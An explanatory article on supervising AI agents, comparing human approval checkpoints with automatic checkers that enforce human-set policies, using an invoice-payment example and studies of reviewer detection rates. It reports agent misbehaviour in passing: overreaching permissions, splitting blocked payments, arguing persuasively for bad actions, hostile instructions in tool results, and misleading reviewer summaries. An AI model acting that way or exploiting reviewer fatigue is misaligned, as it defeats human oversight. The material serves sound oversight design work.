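# Human-in-the-loop and human-as-reference designs for supervising AI agents

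## Feedback loops and the places a person can occupy in them

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing an action, carrying it out through software tools and reading the result. Because it acts, it can do damage that a chatbot cannot. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists silently deleted files, leaked data and unauthorised financial transactions among the possible harms. It adds that nobody can test for all of these harms beforehand, because an agent works out its own sequence of steps. Someone therefore has to supervise the agent while it runs.

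A person can supervise an agent's feedback loop in two broad ways. In a human-in-the-loop design, the agent's cycle stops at a given point until a person responds. In a human-as-reference design, a person sets goals, limits and permissions in advance, and the cycle normally runs without them, referring only exceptions to them. "Human-as-reference" is a descriptive label borrowed from control engineering rather than a settled term, and it overlaps with "human on the loop", "supervisory control" and "management by exception".

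### The parts of a loop

A feedback loop is a cycle in which a system measures its state, compares it with the desired state and acts to reduce the difference. With a thermostat, someone sets the dial to 20°C. This is the reference, which the loop has to achieve or respect. A sensor reads 18°C (the measurement). The thermostat subtracts the measurement from the reference (the comparison) and, because the room is two degrees too cold, switches on the boiler (the action). If somebody then opens a window, the temperature falls, the gap widens and the boiler runs for longer. Engineers call an outside influence like this a disturbance. The thermostat responds only to the temperature, so it needs no information about the window.

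The controller in a feedback loop can be a person. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (Schrills and Franke, 2026), which takes this scheme from Norbert Wiener's cybernetics, compares a technician minding an industrial oven with an automatic controller doing the same job. Both have a target temperature, read the current one and turn the heat up or down. A person can therefore take over any one part of a loop and leave the rest to a machine.

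An agent's cycle has the same parts, less tidily arranged. The model receives its instructions and produces a tool call, which is a structured request to another piece of software: look up this order, pay this supplier. The software executes the request and returns a result. That result joins the text the model is working from, and the model chooses its next step accordingly, until it judges the goal met or something stops it. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, put this into control notation. In simplified form, the action at time *t* is

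*u*(*t*) = π( *I*(*t* − τ); θ, ζ )

where π is the rule for choosing actions, *I* is the information available (observations, memory, tool outputs, messages from people), τ is a delay, θ stands for the controller's adjustable parameters and ζ is a "goal descriptor", in effect the reference. Two details matter for supervision. The agent always acts on slightly old information, because tools and models take time to respond. And ζ carries no guarantee of staying put: in the most permissive systems that Eslami and Yu describe, the agent can revise its own objectives as it runs, which is awkward for anyone who thought they had set them.

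### Forty agents paying invoices

Suppose a company has 40 agents that pay its suppliers, each proposing 30 payments an hour. Together they propose 1,200 payments an hour, or one every three seconds. The company's policy lets agents pay only suppliers on an approved list, only into the bank account on file, and only when the invoice matches a purchase order and a delivery record. They may not pay the same invoice twice, and a manager must approve any payment above $10,000.

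The policy is the reference. An agent measures by reading the invoice and looking up the order, the delivery record and the ledger, and it acts by paying. Disturbances occur throughout the day, such as a supplier changing banks, a clerk entering an order late, or a fraudster sending a convincing bill for goods nobody ordered.

A thermostat can be wrong for ten minutes without much harm because the next comparison corrects the error, but money sent to a fraudster may never come back. The most important comparison is therefore the one made on the proposed payment, before the agent acts. A human-in-the-loop design gives this comparison to a person at a checkpoint, where the agent stops and waits for someone to approve, reject or change what it proposes. A human-as-reference design gives it to a checker, an automatic component made of rules or another model that compares a proposed action with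 the reference.

### Where a person can stand

People can do other jobs in the loop besides approving and setting the policy. The same company could employ people in any of these places, and most companies would fill several at once.

| Place | What the person does with the invoices | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Approving actions | Reads each proposed payment and releases or rejects it | Every payment |
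| Watching | Follows a live list of payments and can stop an agent | Whenever they look |
| Setting the reference | Writes the payment policy and revises it | When the business changes |
| Handling exceptions | Decides the cases that the agent or the checker passes up | Every exception |
| Auditing afterwards | Samples completed payments and looks for patterns of error | Weekly or monthly |

Escalation means passing a case to a person because the agent or the checker is not allowed to settle it or is unable to. An exception is a case that meets the conditions for escalation, such as an invoice for $14,000 or one with new bank details.

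Setting the reference is the hardest of these places for people to give up. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, call the point where human-authorised standards enter a system its "anchor". They argue that an agent's internal record cannot always show whether the agent has drifted from its goal, so the standard for judging that has to come from outside. In their view, machines may do the routine checking and the execution, but people must still authorise and revise the purposes. The argument leaves open how often anyone needs to check.

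Auditing can catch problems that exception handling misses. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to monitor chat messages for bomb threats. The agent flags suspicious messages to an intelligence officer. People outside that process sample both flagged and unflagged messages, compare the flags with threats they hear of from other sources, and change the agent's prompt or training in response. The unflagged sample is important because an officer who saw only the flagged messages would never learn what the agent had missed, nor would a manager who saw only the invoices that a checker sent up learn what the checker had missed.

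### Inner and outer loops

The auditors in that example arrive too late to affect any message they read, but they still close a slower loop. Loops of different speeds often sit one inside another. In an aeroplane, an inner loop holds attitude from moment to moment, a loop around it holds heading and altitude, and the outermost loop follows the flight plan. A pilot using autopilot has left the inner loop but remains in the outer one. Engineers call it cascade control when the output of a slow loop sets the reference of a faster one. A company's auditors do much the same when their findings lead to a tighter payment policy.

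How slow a loop can be and still count as supervision is partly a matter of taste. *Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017) includes both a drone operator in a tight control loop and the programmers of an autonomous car, whose loop may take years to complete. One person can also work in two loops. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer, Miller et al., 2026) models oversight as a loop of monitoring, deciding and intervening around the loop in which the task gets done. In its example, a radiologist uses a diagnostic system to do her job in the inner loop. In the outer loop, she overrides the system's errors and reports recurring ones to others.

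With invoices, each agent completes its inner loop once every two minutes. Exceptions might reach a manager several times an hour, audits might happen weekly, and the policy might change once a quarter. Relying on the slower loops means finding faults late. The agents propose 48,000 payments in a 40-hour week, so a fault that appears on Monday morning can affect many of them before a Friday audit finds it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same trade-off in general terms. People who set objectives and review aggregate performance can cover a great many decisions, but they learn of individual harm late.

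### Can the cycle complete if the person does nothing?

This question separates the two designs. The person is in the loop if the answer is no and outside it if the answer is yes, regardless of how the product is marketed.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a human in the loop from a human on the loop by their causal roles. A human in the loop is a "gate" because the process produces no output without their contribution. A human on the loop is a "switch" who can redirect a process that would otherwise run by itself. Baum and Laux point out that a widely used scale of automation, published by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens in 2000, makes this difference just another step between levels. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, while at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time.

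Whether a veto window puts a person in the loop depends on what happens when that person doesn't respond. Suppose a company holds each payment for ten minutes, during which a clerk may cancel it. If the clerk is at lunch, the payment still goes out, so the clerk is not in the loop. If the company changes one setting so that unanswered payments expire, the clerk has the same screen and buttons, but the design is now human-in-the-loop because no payment goes out without the clerk's approval.

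A person watching a live feed of payments with a stop button is also outside the loop, because payments go through until the person presses it. Being outside the loop does not by itself make the design human-as-reference. The watcher sees every payment, not just exceptions, and without a stated policy and a checker that applies it, only the agent or the watcher compares payments with the policy.

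A person who approves an agent's whole plan is in the loop for the plan but not for its individual steps. Suppose an agent proposes to pay 200 listed invoices from a given account and waits for approval. The plan can't go ahead without the person, so they are in the loop for it. Once they agree, the agent makes each payment without them, and the approved plan serves as the reference for the individual steps. Baum and Laux handle such cases by asking which process is under discussion. In their example, a driver's position differs for each of three processes in a car. The car needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless overridden, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could intervene, though the driver may have adjusted the braking settings beforehand. It also helps to ask, as Haldar does on his blog about AI agents, whether the person is approving the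 final result, the path to it, or the agent's reading of the goal. In the invoice example, the person approves the intended path before seeing any results.

Baum and Laux apply their own test too loosely in one case. They class decisions "released only after batch review" as on-the-loop supervision with a delay. But if no decision is released until someone has reviewed the batch, the reviewer is a gate by their definition. The label should depend on what happens when the reviewer is absent.

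Human-as-reference designs also contain gates. The $14,000 invoice waits for a manager, so the manager is in the loop for that invoice. The test must therefore be applied to the ordinary case or, better, to each kind of action separately. Baum and Laux count limits set in advance as a form of human involvement, which they call "anticipatory", only if someone can inspect how the system behaves and revise the limits. A payment ceiling that nobody can revise would not qualify.

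A person's place in the loop does not measure how much attention they pay. Baum and Laux say that a person who clicks "approve" without judgement is in the loop but is not overseeing anything. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts their distinction and says that a gate passed as a matter of routine supplies no oversight. That works as a definition, but how many errors real approvers catch is an empirical question, and the number need not be zero.

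### Where the labels come from

The vocabulary comes from several fields that were describing different things, the oldest being the remote operation of machines. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people could control undersea vehicles and their manipulators when a computer did part of the work. In what Sheridan called supervisory control, operators program a computer from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer closes its own control loop around the task. The machine may keep running while the operator steps in to adjust it, or it may carry out one instruction, report back and wait for the next. A slow communications link does less harm in both cases, because the computer makes the fast corrections at the machine's end.

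The same idea spread to process plants and cockpits, and its drawbacks for operators were apparent early. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs that gave operators very high levels of responsibility and very little to do. In aviation, being in the "loop" often meant knowing what the system was doing more than having authority over it. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) trace this history in *Humanwashing*, noting that Endsley and Kiris (1995) used "out-of-the-loop" chiefly for people who had lost track of what the system was doing. They also cite Billings's 1991 phrase "management by consent", for automation that requires the pilot's involvement.

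The debate on autonomous weapons turned the labels into categories of authority. In a 2012 report, Human Rights Watch sorted weapons by whether a human must instigate the action (in the loop), may abort it (on the loop) or plays no part (out of the loop). Leins and Kaspersen (2021), in the Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"*, complain that policymakers adopted "on the loop" to distance people further from the systems. They say the human "in the loop" was originally an engineering idea, a person who could halt the machine, which is close to Human Rights Watch's definition of "on the loop".

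In machine learning, the phrase instead referred to people who label training data or correct a model so that it improves. Rahwan's example is anyone who marks an email as spam. Mitchell and colleagues observe that all these meanings now apply to the user of an AI agent, who has to prevent harm like a pilot and authorise consequential actions like a weapons operator, and whose clicks may also become training data.

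Management by exception is a business practice usually credited to Frederick W. Taylor's *Shop Management* (1903). Managers set expected results, and staff handle whatever falls within them and report only significant deviations. Favourable deviations can also deserve a look. If an agent suddenly clears twice its usual number of invoices without raising an exception, it may have become more efficient, or its checker may have stopped working.

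Current usage is inconsistent. Rahwan counts exception handling as "in the loop". *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) reserves "human-in-the-loop" for systems where AI drives the decisions and people intervene selectively, which many others would call "on the loop". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds another category, "over the loop", for setting objectives and reviewing totals. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) ties "on the loop" to low-risk systems, so the label depends on the stakes rather than on what the person does. Morris (2026), in *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, uses "on the loop" for developers who build and manage the working loop of their coding agents. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) equates it with supervisory control, but also extends the loop to design, deployment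 and governance, which would include almost everyone at the company.

Wilson and colleagues would drop the loop metaphor. They argue that a control loop needs a return path, which a typical decision system lacks. For example, data about a loan applicant goes in and a decision comes out, but the outcome does not routinely flow back. Calling the clerk beside such a system a "human in the loop" therefore gives an unwarranted impression of safety. The objection is weaker for agents, which read the results of their actions and act again, but it still applies to the people around them. A clerk who approves an agent's payments and never learns which ones were fraudulent is a gate in the agent's loop but has no feedback loop of their own.

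## Approval checkpoints and how many errors they catch

The safety a checkpoint adds depends on the reviewer's detection rate, which is the share of harmful actions the reviewer stops. In a 2026 test, 1,053 people reviewing a coding agent's commands stopped about one in seven of the harmful ones.

### One approval, step by step

Suppose one of the 40 invoice agents reads a bill for $14,000. The model produces a tool call with the supplier, the bank account and the amount. The harness, the software that runs the model and its tools, intercepts the call before it reaches the bank and halts the run because the amount is above $10,000.

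The harness then saves the text the model has been working from, the results of earlier steps and the pending payment, so the agent can resume hours later without repeating its work. Next, the manager receives a request. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* proposes a design in which the request contains the state of the task, the proposed action, the agent's confidence and any limits that apply. In that design, a separate component looks up who holds the relevant role, chooses a channel such as email or a messaging app, and returns the answer to the agent.

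If the manager approves, the harness releases the payment as written. If she edits it, perhaps because the supplier delivered only part of the order, the harness pays the corrected amount. If she rejects it, the agent typically receives the refusal like any other tool result and uses it to choose its next step.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets out the same minimum and adds that the person's decision should be explicit and recorded. It describes two commercial versions. OpenAI's Operator, an early browser agent, asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, offers a simple confirmation and a "return of control", in which the person can change the details of an action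 or add context before it runs.

A saved state can go out of date. If the manager approves Friday's request on Monday, a colleague may have paid the invoice by hand in the meantime. A well-designed harness therefore checks the ledger again after approval and before releasing the payment, so that the company doesn't pay twice.

Checkpoints also differ in what the agent does while it waits. At a blocking checkpoint, it does nothing. With asynchronous approval, it sets the payment aside and works on other invoices until the answer arrives. Either way, the $14,000 can't go out until the manager approves it. But an agent that keeps working may take steps that assume she will approve, and somebody has to undo them if she refuses.

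### Actions, plans and finished results

A person can approve a single action, a plan or a finished result, and each choice hides something different.

| What the person approves | What they see | What can get past them |
|---|---|---|
| A single action | One tool call, just before it runs | A harmful sequence whose steps each look ordinary |
| A plan | The intended steps, before any of them runs | Departures from the plan |
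| A finished result | The output, before anyone relies on it | Damage done along the way, or a right answer reached by a wrong method |

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how developers build agents, treats the choice of which actions need approval as a setting of the harness. A company can adjust it for each task and tool, so the same agent can ask for approval for every action in one project and for none in another.

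A developer may read every line of code that an agent writes and still not learn that it deleted a database or opened a file of passwords, because neither action leaves a trace in the code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about how they review agents' code and actions. Developers who reviewed code carefully were not noticeably more careful about actions. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers the figure was 67%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

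Plans seem to get more scrutiny than actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the agent's plans. A plan arrives at a natural pause, is written in ordinary language and concerns the user's original goal. It is also easy to reject, since no work has started.

Neither figure measures how many errors reviewers catch. If only one permission prompt in a hundred were for a harmful action, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of the prompts. Many of the rejected plans were presumably harmless, but the user wanted the task done differently. To measure the detection rate, someone has to plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch.

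### How much the person's answer can change

Some checkpoints only let a person approve or reject an action, while others allow a conversation. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) classify designs by how far the person's answers can affect the outcome. They borrow the "oracle machine" from computability theory, the study of what programs can and can't compute. An oracle machine is a program that stops at certain points, asks an outside source a question and continues with the answer. In their scheme, the source is a person.

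A question counts as a "real query" if different answers can lead to different possible outputs. Being able to halt the machine does not count. This gives three classes, which Chiodo and colleagues illustrate with a route planner:

- **Trivial monitoring** has no real queries. The planner offers one route, and the driver accepts or rejects it. The route itself depends only on the machine.
- **Endpoint action** has exactly one real query, at the end, and the answer is the output. The planner offers several routes, and the driver picks one.
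- **Involved interaction** has more than one real query, possibly with no limit fixed in advance. The driver and the planner work out together when to leave, where to stop and which kind of road to take.

In the paper's mathematical terms, these correspond to a total function, a many-one reduction and a Turing reduction. In practice, twenty yes-or-no questions can distinguish more than a million routes (2^20), which is too many for any driver to pick from a list.

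Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because every real question reveals something about what the machine is doing, and the interaction gives the person more chances to correct course. Their case is theoretical, and the formal classes can make a bad checkpoint look better than it is. When a coding agent tries another approach after a refusal, even a plain "no" changes what can happen next. A session with a hundred permission prompts would therefore count as involved interaction, even if the user pressed the same key every time. Chiodo and colleagues themselves warn that frequent interaction can be mistaken for serious engagement.

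### The argument for checkpoints, premise by premise

An approval checkpoint makes an agent stop before it acts so that a person can review the proposed action. For the reviewer to refuse a harmful action, five conditions must all hold: they must see what matters, be able to judge it, have time, have the authority to refuse, and still be paying attention. If each condition held for 80% of harmful actions, independently of the others, the reviewer would stop only about a third of those actions.

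Passi and Singh give a similar list in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 primer from the research institute Data & Society. They say effective oversight requires knowledge of what the system can and can't do, observation of what it is doing, control over how it behaves, and timely intervention when it fails. Companies that build agents tend to support intervention, with pause buttons and approval prompts, and to neglect knowledge and observation. A confirmation prompt is much easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done.

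#### Seeing what matters

Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent's figures fell within the permitted tolerance, and anyone reviewing the result would have approved it. When the researchers reconstructed the agent's work, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that fly happened to move at close to the average speed.

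Approving actions one by one would not necessarily have helped, because permission prompts often show a command without showing its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and counts 31 in which the approval prompt was uninformative. In one case, the user approved `python3 setup.py`, a routine-looking command that executes whatever `setup.py` contains, from a prompt that showed the file's name but not its contents.

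Showing people everything the agents do doesn't solve the problem. In one test that Passi and Singh describe, a team of five agents exchanged 90 messages and produced a 7,230-word log to work out which two birthplaces of US presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. Passi and Singh prefer showing people a few well-chosen cues. For example, the laboratory's lead researcher on the project checks an analysis of walking flies by plotting the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly's legs alternate, so one line should rise as the other falls. If this doesn't happen, something went wrong earlier in the analysis.

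An attacker can also tamper with what the reviewer sees. The *Singapore Consensus* cites work in which Google DeepMind researchers anticipate attacks designed to show the reviewer a harmless-looking summary.

#### Being able to judge it

The leg plot works as a check because the researcher knows how flies walk. It would not have revealed another error he described. Python numbers the first item in a list 0 and MATLAB numbers it 1, so an agent that moves data between the two can attach every label to the wrong frame of the video. The code still runs and the graph looks plausible. Catching this error takes someone who knows both the biology and the software and suspects that particular mistake.

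Developers report the same difficulty in the survey by Wu and colleagues, where 51% found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code and 55% had trouble reviewing changes that were large or spanned several files. Developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line displays of what has changed) were less likely to approve four types of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands and changes to live systems. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. People who read diffs may also just be more cautious, although the survey found that careful code review in general was not associated with careful approval.

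#### Having time

A real checkpoint has an advantage over a stop button because the agent waits. Chiodo and colleagues describe the March 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The car's software first detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision but warned the safety driver only 0.2 seconds before it. They class this as human-in-the-loop with trivial monitoring. But if the test is what happens when the person does nothing, the driver was outside the loop, because the car kept going without waiting for the driver's approval.

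People at checkpoints decide quickly, even though they can take longer. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people approved 18 actions of a simulated assistant one at a time. They spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18, or about eight seconds each. That is enough time to decide whether an assistant should buy a lounge pass, but not to read a script. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents produce. Whether a company can give reviewers more time depends on its staffing.

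#### Having the authority to refuse

A developer can reject any action an agent proposes on their own computer, but a clerk may find it harder to reject payments when their employer counts how many go out each day. Chiodo and colleagues list lack of courage among the ways a human reviewer can fail. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations name in advance who may halt an agent, withdraw its passwords or make it redo the work.

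The authority can also be too narrow. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, recommends that tools let users distinguish between denying one action and ruling out an entire approach. If a manager blocks a payment to a suspicious account, she probably doesn't want the agent to split it into two smaller payments to the same account, but a denial that applies only to the first tool call leaves the agent free to try.

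#### Staying attentive

Passi and Singh do not include attention among their four conditions, though they observe that a reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one because people become complacent. Of the five premises, the one about attention has the most direct experimental evidence.

### The test with 1,053 people

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in a purpose-built environment and approved or refused its actions when prompted. They knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command could not cause any damage.

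The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. An automatic check, which uses a model to review each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people blocked 6 that the check had allowed. The remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
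|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both the check and the tester to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, just over half a percentage point more than the check alone.

The testers did worse as prompts accumulated. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. People usually call this decline approval fatigue. But even early on, about five testers in six approved the dangerous command, so fatigue within the session can't account for most of the misses. Some testers may already have had the habit of clicking "approve".

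One weakness in the comparison between early and late prompts is that each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people or at least different sessions. Testers who click through prompts without reading them reach the fiftieth sooner, so part of the drop may reflect who got that far.

There are larger reasons for caution. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it sells Claude Code and published the result to explain why it was making the automatic check the default. The testers were not working in their own codebases and had nothing to lose if a command wiped the disk, so developers with their own work at stake might read more carefully. The experiment also tested only permission requests for single commands, so it provides little evidence about reviews of plans or finished code. The 89% figure also doesn't measure how many safe commands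 the check would block, which matters to anyone who uses it.

On the other hand, the study may understate how often people miss dangerous commands, because the planted ones were obvious and a subtle one would presumably have fooled more people. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is so wide that it probably holds despite these objections for obvious dangers in long coding sessions. But the 13.6% figure should not be applied to a finance manager who receives three requests a day.

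### Why reviewers stop looking

Psychologists have several explanations for this kind of failure. Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring. A developer may stop to read the first permission prompt of the day but approve the fortieth before reading the command. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without checking it. It develops from reasonable experience, since an agent that was right the last 200 times is probably right again.

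The rare-target effect can occur even when people are trying hard. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a task modelled on luggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything learn to stop searching sooner. Reading commands is a different task from scanning images, but a reviewer of agents is looking for targets that are as rare or rarer. If one command among more than 50 prompts is dangerous, the prevalence is under 2%, and fraud in a well-run payments department should be rarer still.

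A reviewer can therefore become less reliable as the agent improves, because errors become rarer. Adding approval prompts as a precaution has a similar effect. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers 500. The second guard's routine referrals use up the attention the reviewer needs for the dangerous one, although most people would consider that guard safer. The paper supports this with modelling and has no data from human reviewers.

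Many people deal with approval prompts by switching them off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and that 62% of users have at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 of the 290 reports of mishandled files involved users who had let the agent act without asking, compared with 31 that involved uninformative prompts. Because the sample includes only mishaps, it can't show how often automatic approval leads to one, but it does show that users may have switched off a checkpoint before they need it. *Let the Agent Do It?* cautions designers not to treat repeated approval as a sign that users want the action approved in future, since they may only be tired.

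Warning people about the risks may not help much. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents reported often approving some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained when the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action. These data are self-reported by volunteers and can't establish that knowing about incidents makes people careless, because people who approve freely may run into more incidents.

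### An experiment that favours asking

People did much better in Yan's experiment. She recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and spending. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the user's tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying travel insurance. One group chose whether to approve each action. A second group reviewed only the 10 actions that a model referred to them, including all 7 that went beyond the tasks. A third wrote standing rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

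The people who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and let through 94% of the necessary actions. The second group blocked 53.9% of the overreach. The rule-writers blocked about 20 percentage points less than the first group, mostly because they had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then said yes when asked. This difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

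The contrast with Anthropic's 13.6% has several possible causes. Overreach made up 39% of the actions that Yan's participants saw, so it was not rare. The day lasted about two minutes, so they had little time to tire. Participants had also just answered questions about which actions they would want an assistant to take, and they could understand every request without technical knowledge. Any of these would raise the detection rate, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

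The definition of an error also varies. In Yan's first group, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, while only 21% let the assistant post publicly that the user was travelling. Both actions went beyond the task, but the phone call was hardly harmful, and some participants may have been glad of it. Counting such approvals as failures makes the reviewers look worse than they were. A sample of 113 people in a short simulation with no real money or messages at stake is also weak evidence for any general rate.

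The second group answered 10 prompts instead of 18 but blocked no more of the overreach, which casts some doubt on the idea that fewer prompts make better reviewers. Both numbers may be too small for fatigue to matter, and the 10 prompts were still mostly overreach, so neither group saw a long run of harmless requests that could have made it less careful. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves. That is sensible if people read a rare, serious request more carefully than one of many routine ones, but neither experiment tested this.

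## Human intent as the reference for an automatic check

The automatic check that outperformed Anthropic's 1,053 testers is part of a human-as-reference design, in which a person does most of their work before the agent acts.

### The four parts of the design

The design needs a recorded reference, a checker, a response to mismatches and a way to refer cases to a person. Suppose one of the 40 invoice agents proposes to pay $6,200 to an approved supplier, but into a bank account other than the one on file. The company's payment policy is the recorded reference. The checker compares the payment with the policy and finds that the account is wrong. It responds by blocking the payment and sending the agent the reason. If the agent finds no permitted way to pay, the case goes to a manager, who can phone the supplier.

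The checker needs a recorded reference because it would otherwise have to use its own standard for acceptable payments. It also needs a way to refer cases to a person, or software would decide even those that the policy's writer never considered.

The checker's basic responses are to block the action, let the agent try another way, or stop the run. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) describes this as feedback control. The user's intent is the setpoint, or reference, and the checker's verdict goes back into the agent's planning so that the agent can revise its next step. If the agent makes no progress within a set number of attempts, control passes to a person or a safe fallback.

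A checker can also do something milder than refuse. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists six responses: pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer and roll back. If a supplier delivered only half an order, the checker could modify the payment to match. It could also defer the payment until the delivery record arrives. Narrowing means taking away some of the agent's permissions, such as access to a second bank account. Rolling back means undoing an action, which works for a ledger entry but often not for a bank transfer.

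### What a reference can consist of

A reference can be a task instruction, an approved plan, a permission boundary or an organisation's policy. These differ in how much the checker has to interpret.

| Form | With the invoices | What the checker has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Task instruction | "Pay this month's cleaning bills" | Decide which payments the words cover |
| Approved plan | A list of 200 invoices to pay from one account | Compare each payment with the list |
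| Permission boundary | The agent's login can use one account, up to $10,000 a payment | Apply a fixed rule |
| Organisation's policy | The payment policy for all 40 agents | Apply fixed rules to some clauses and interpret others |

A permission boundary is the easiest to enforce because software can apply it without interpretation, but many instructions can't take that form. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examines security rules that developers wrote in CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for Claude Code. An automatic classifier found a matching built-in control for only 16.6% of the rules, and human annotators' labels suggested that even this figure was too high. For example, a checker has to interpret "Never commit secrets" because the rule depends on what a file contains, and Claude Code's permission patterns don't inspect contents.

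Turning a task instruction into a permission boundary also causes errors. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), a small model trained for the job removed at least one permission the agent needed in 21% of tasks. Claude Haiku, a general model given a few examples, did so in 11% of tasks but left more of the risky permissions in place. An invoice agent can't finish its work if it lacks a permission it needs, and it can pay from the wrong account if it has too many.

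### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview in March 2026. Its *Auto mode for Claude Code* presents the feature as a middle option between approving every command and switching off all permission checks. The architecture, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, has all four parts of the design.

#### Which actions need a check

Most actions never reach the checker. The agent can read and search files freely, since neither changes anything. It can also take actions that the user's own narrow rules allow, such as running a code formatter. It can edit files inside the project without a check, because the developer can review and undo those edits through version control. Shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project and most other actions go to the checker.

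Some users have broad rules that allow, say, any command beginning with "python". Auto mode suspends these rules because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check.

The checker is a language model that works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that answers yes or no in a single token, the smallest unit of text a model produces, with instructions to block the action if in doubt. If the filter flags the action, the model reviews the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the filter and skip this slower stage, which saves computation.

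#### What the checker sees

The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because an agent could argue persuasively for a bad action, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly approved it. It also doesn't receive tool results, because a web page or file may contain hostile instructions. When Anthropic tried including both, the checker got worse at catching overreach.

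Anthropic also tried showing the checker only the tool calls, without the user's messages. This version missed the fewest overreaching actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for, because it no longer had their requests as a reference. A command to delete a branch looks the same whether the user requested it or the agent initiated it, so a checker that sees only the command has to treat both cases alike.

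In one incident inside Anthropic, a user asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. Such a role may be legitimate in another task. According to Anthropic, the checker caught the mismatch between the user's request and the access the agent was about to grant.

#### Rules beyond the user's request

The user's messages are only part of the reference. Anthropic also supplies more than twenty rules against actions such as mass deletion, sending out internal data, disabling logs and changing shared systems. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, the checker now also reads the project's CLAUDE.md file.

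Companies can add their own rules in ordinary prose and name the repositories, storage and internal services they trust. Anthropic's configuration guide divides the blocking rules into hard rules, which apply whatever the user asks for, and soft rules, which a listed exception or a user's request for that exact action can override. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but "clean up the repo" doesn't.

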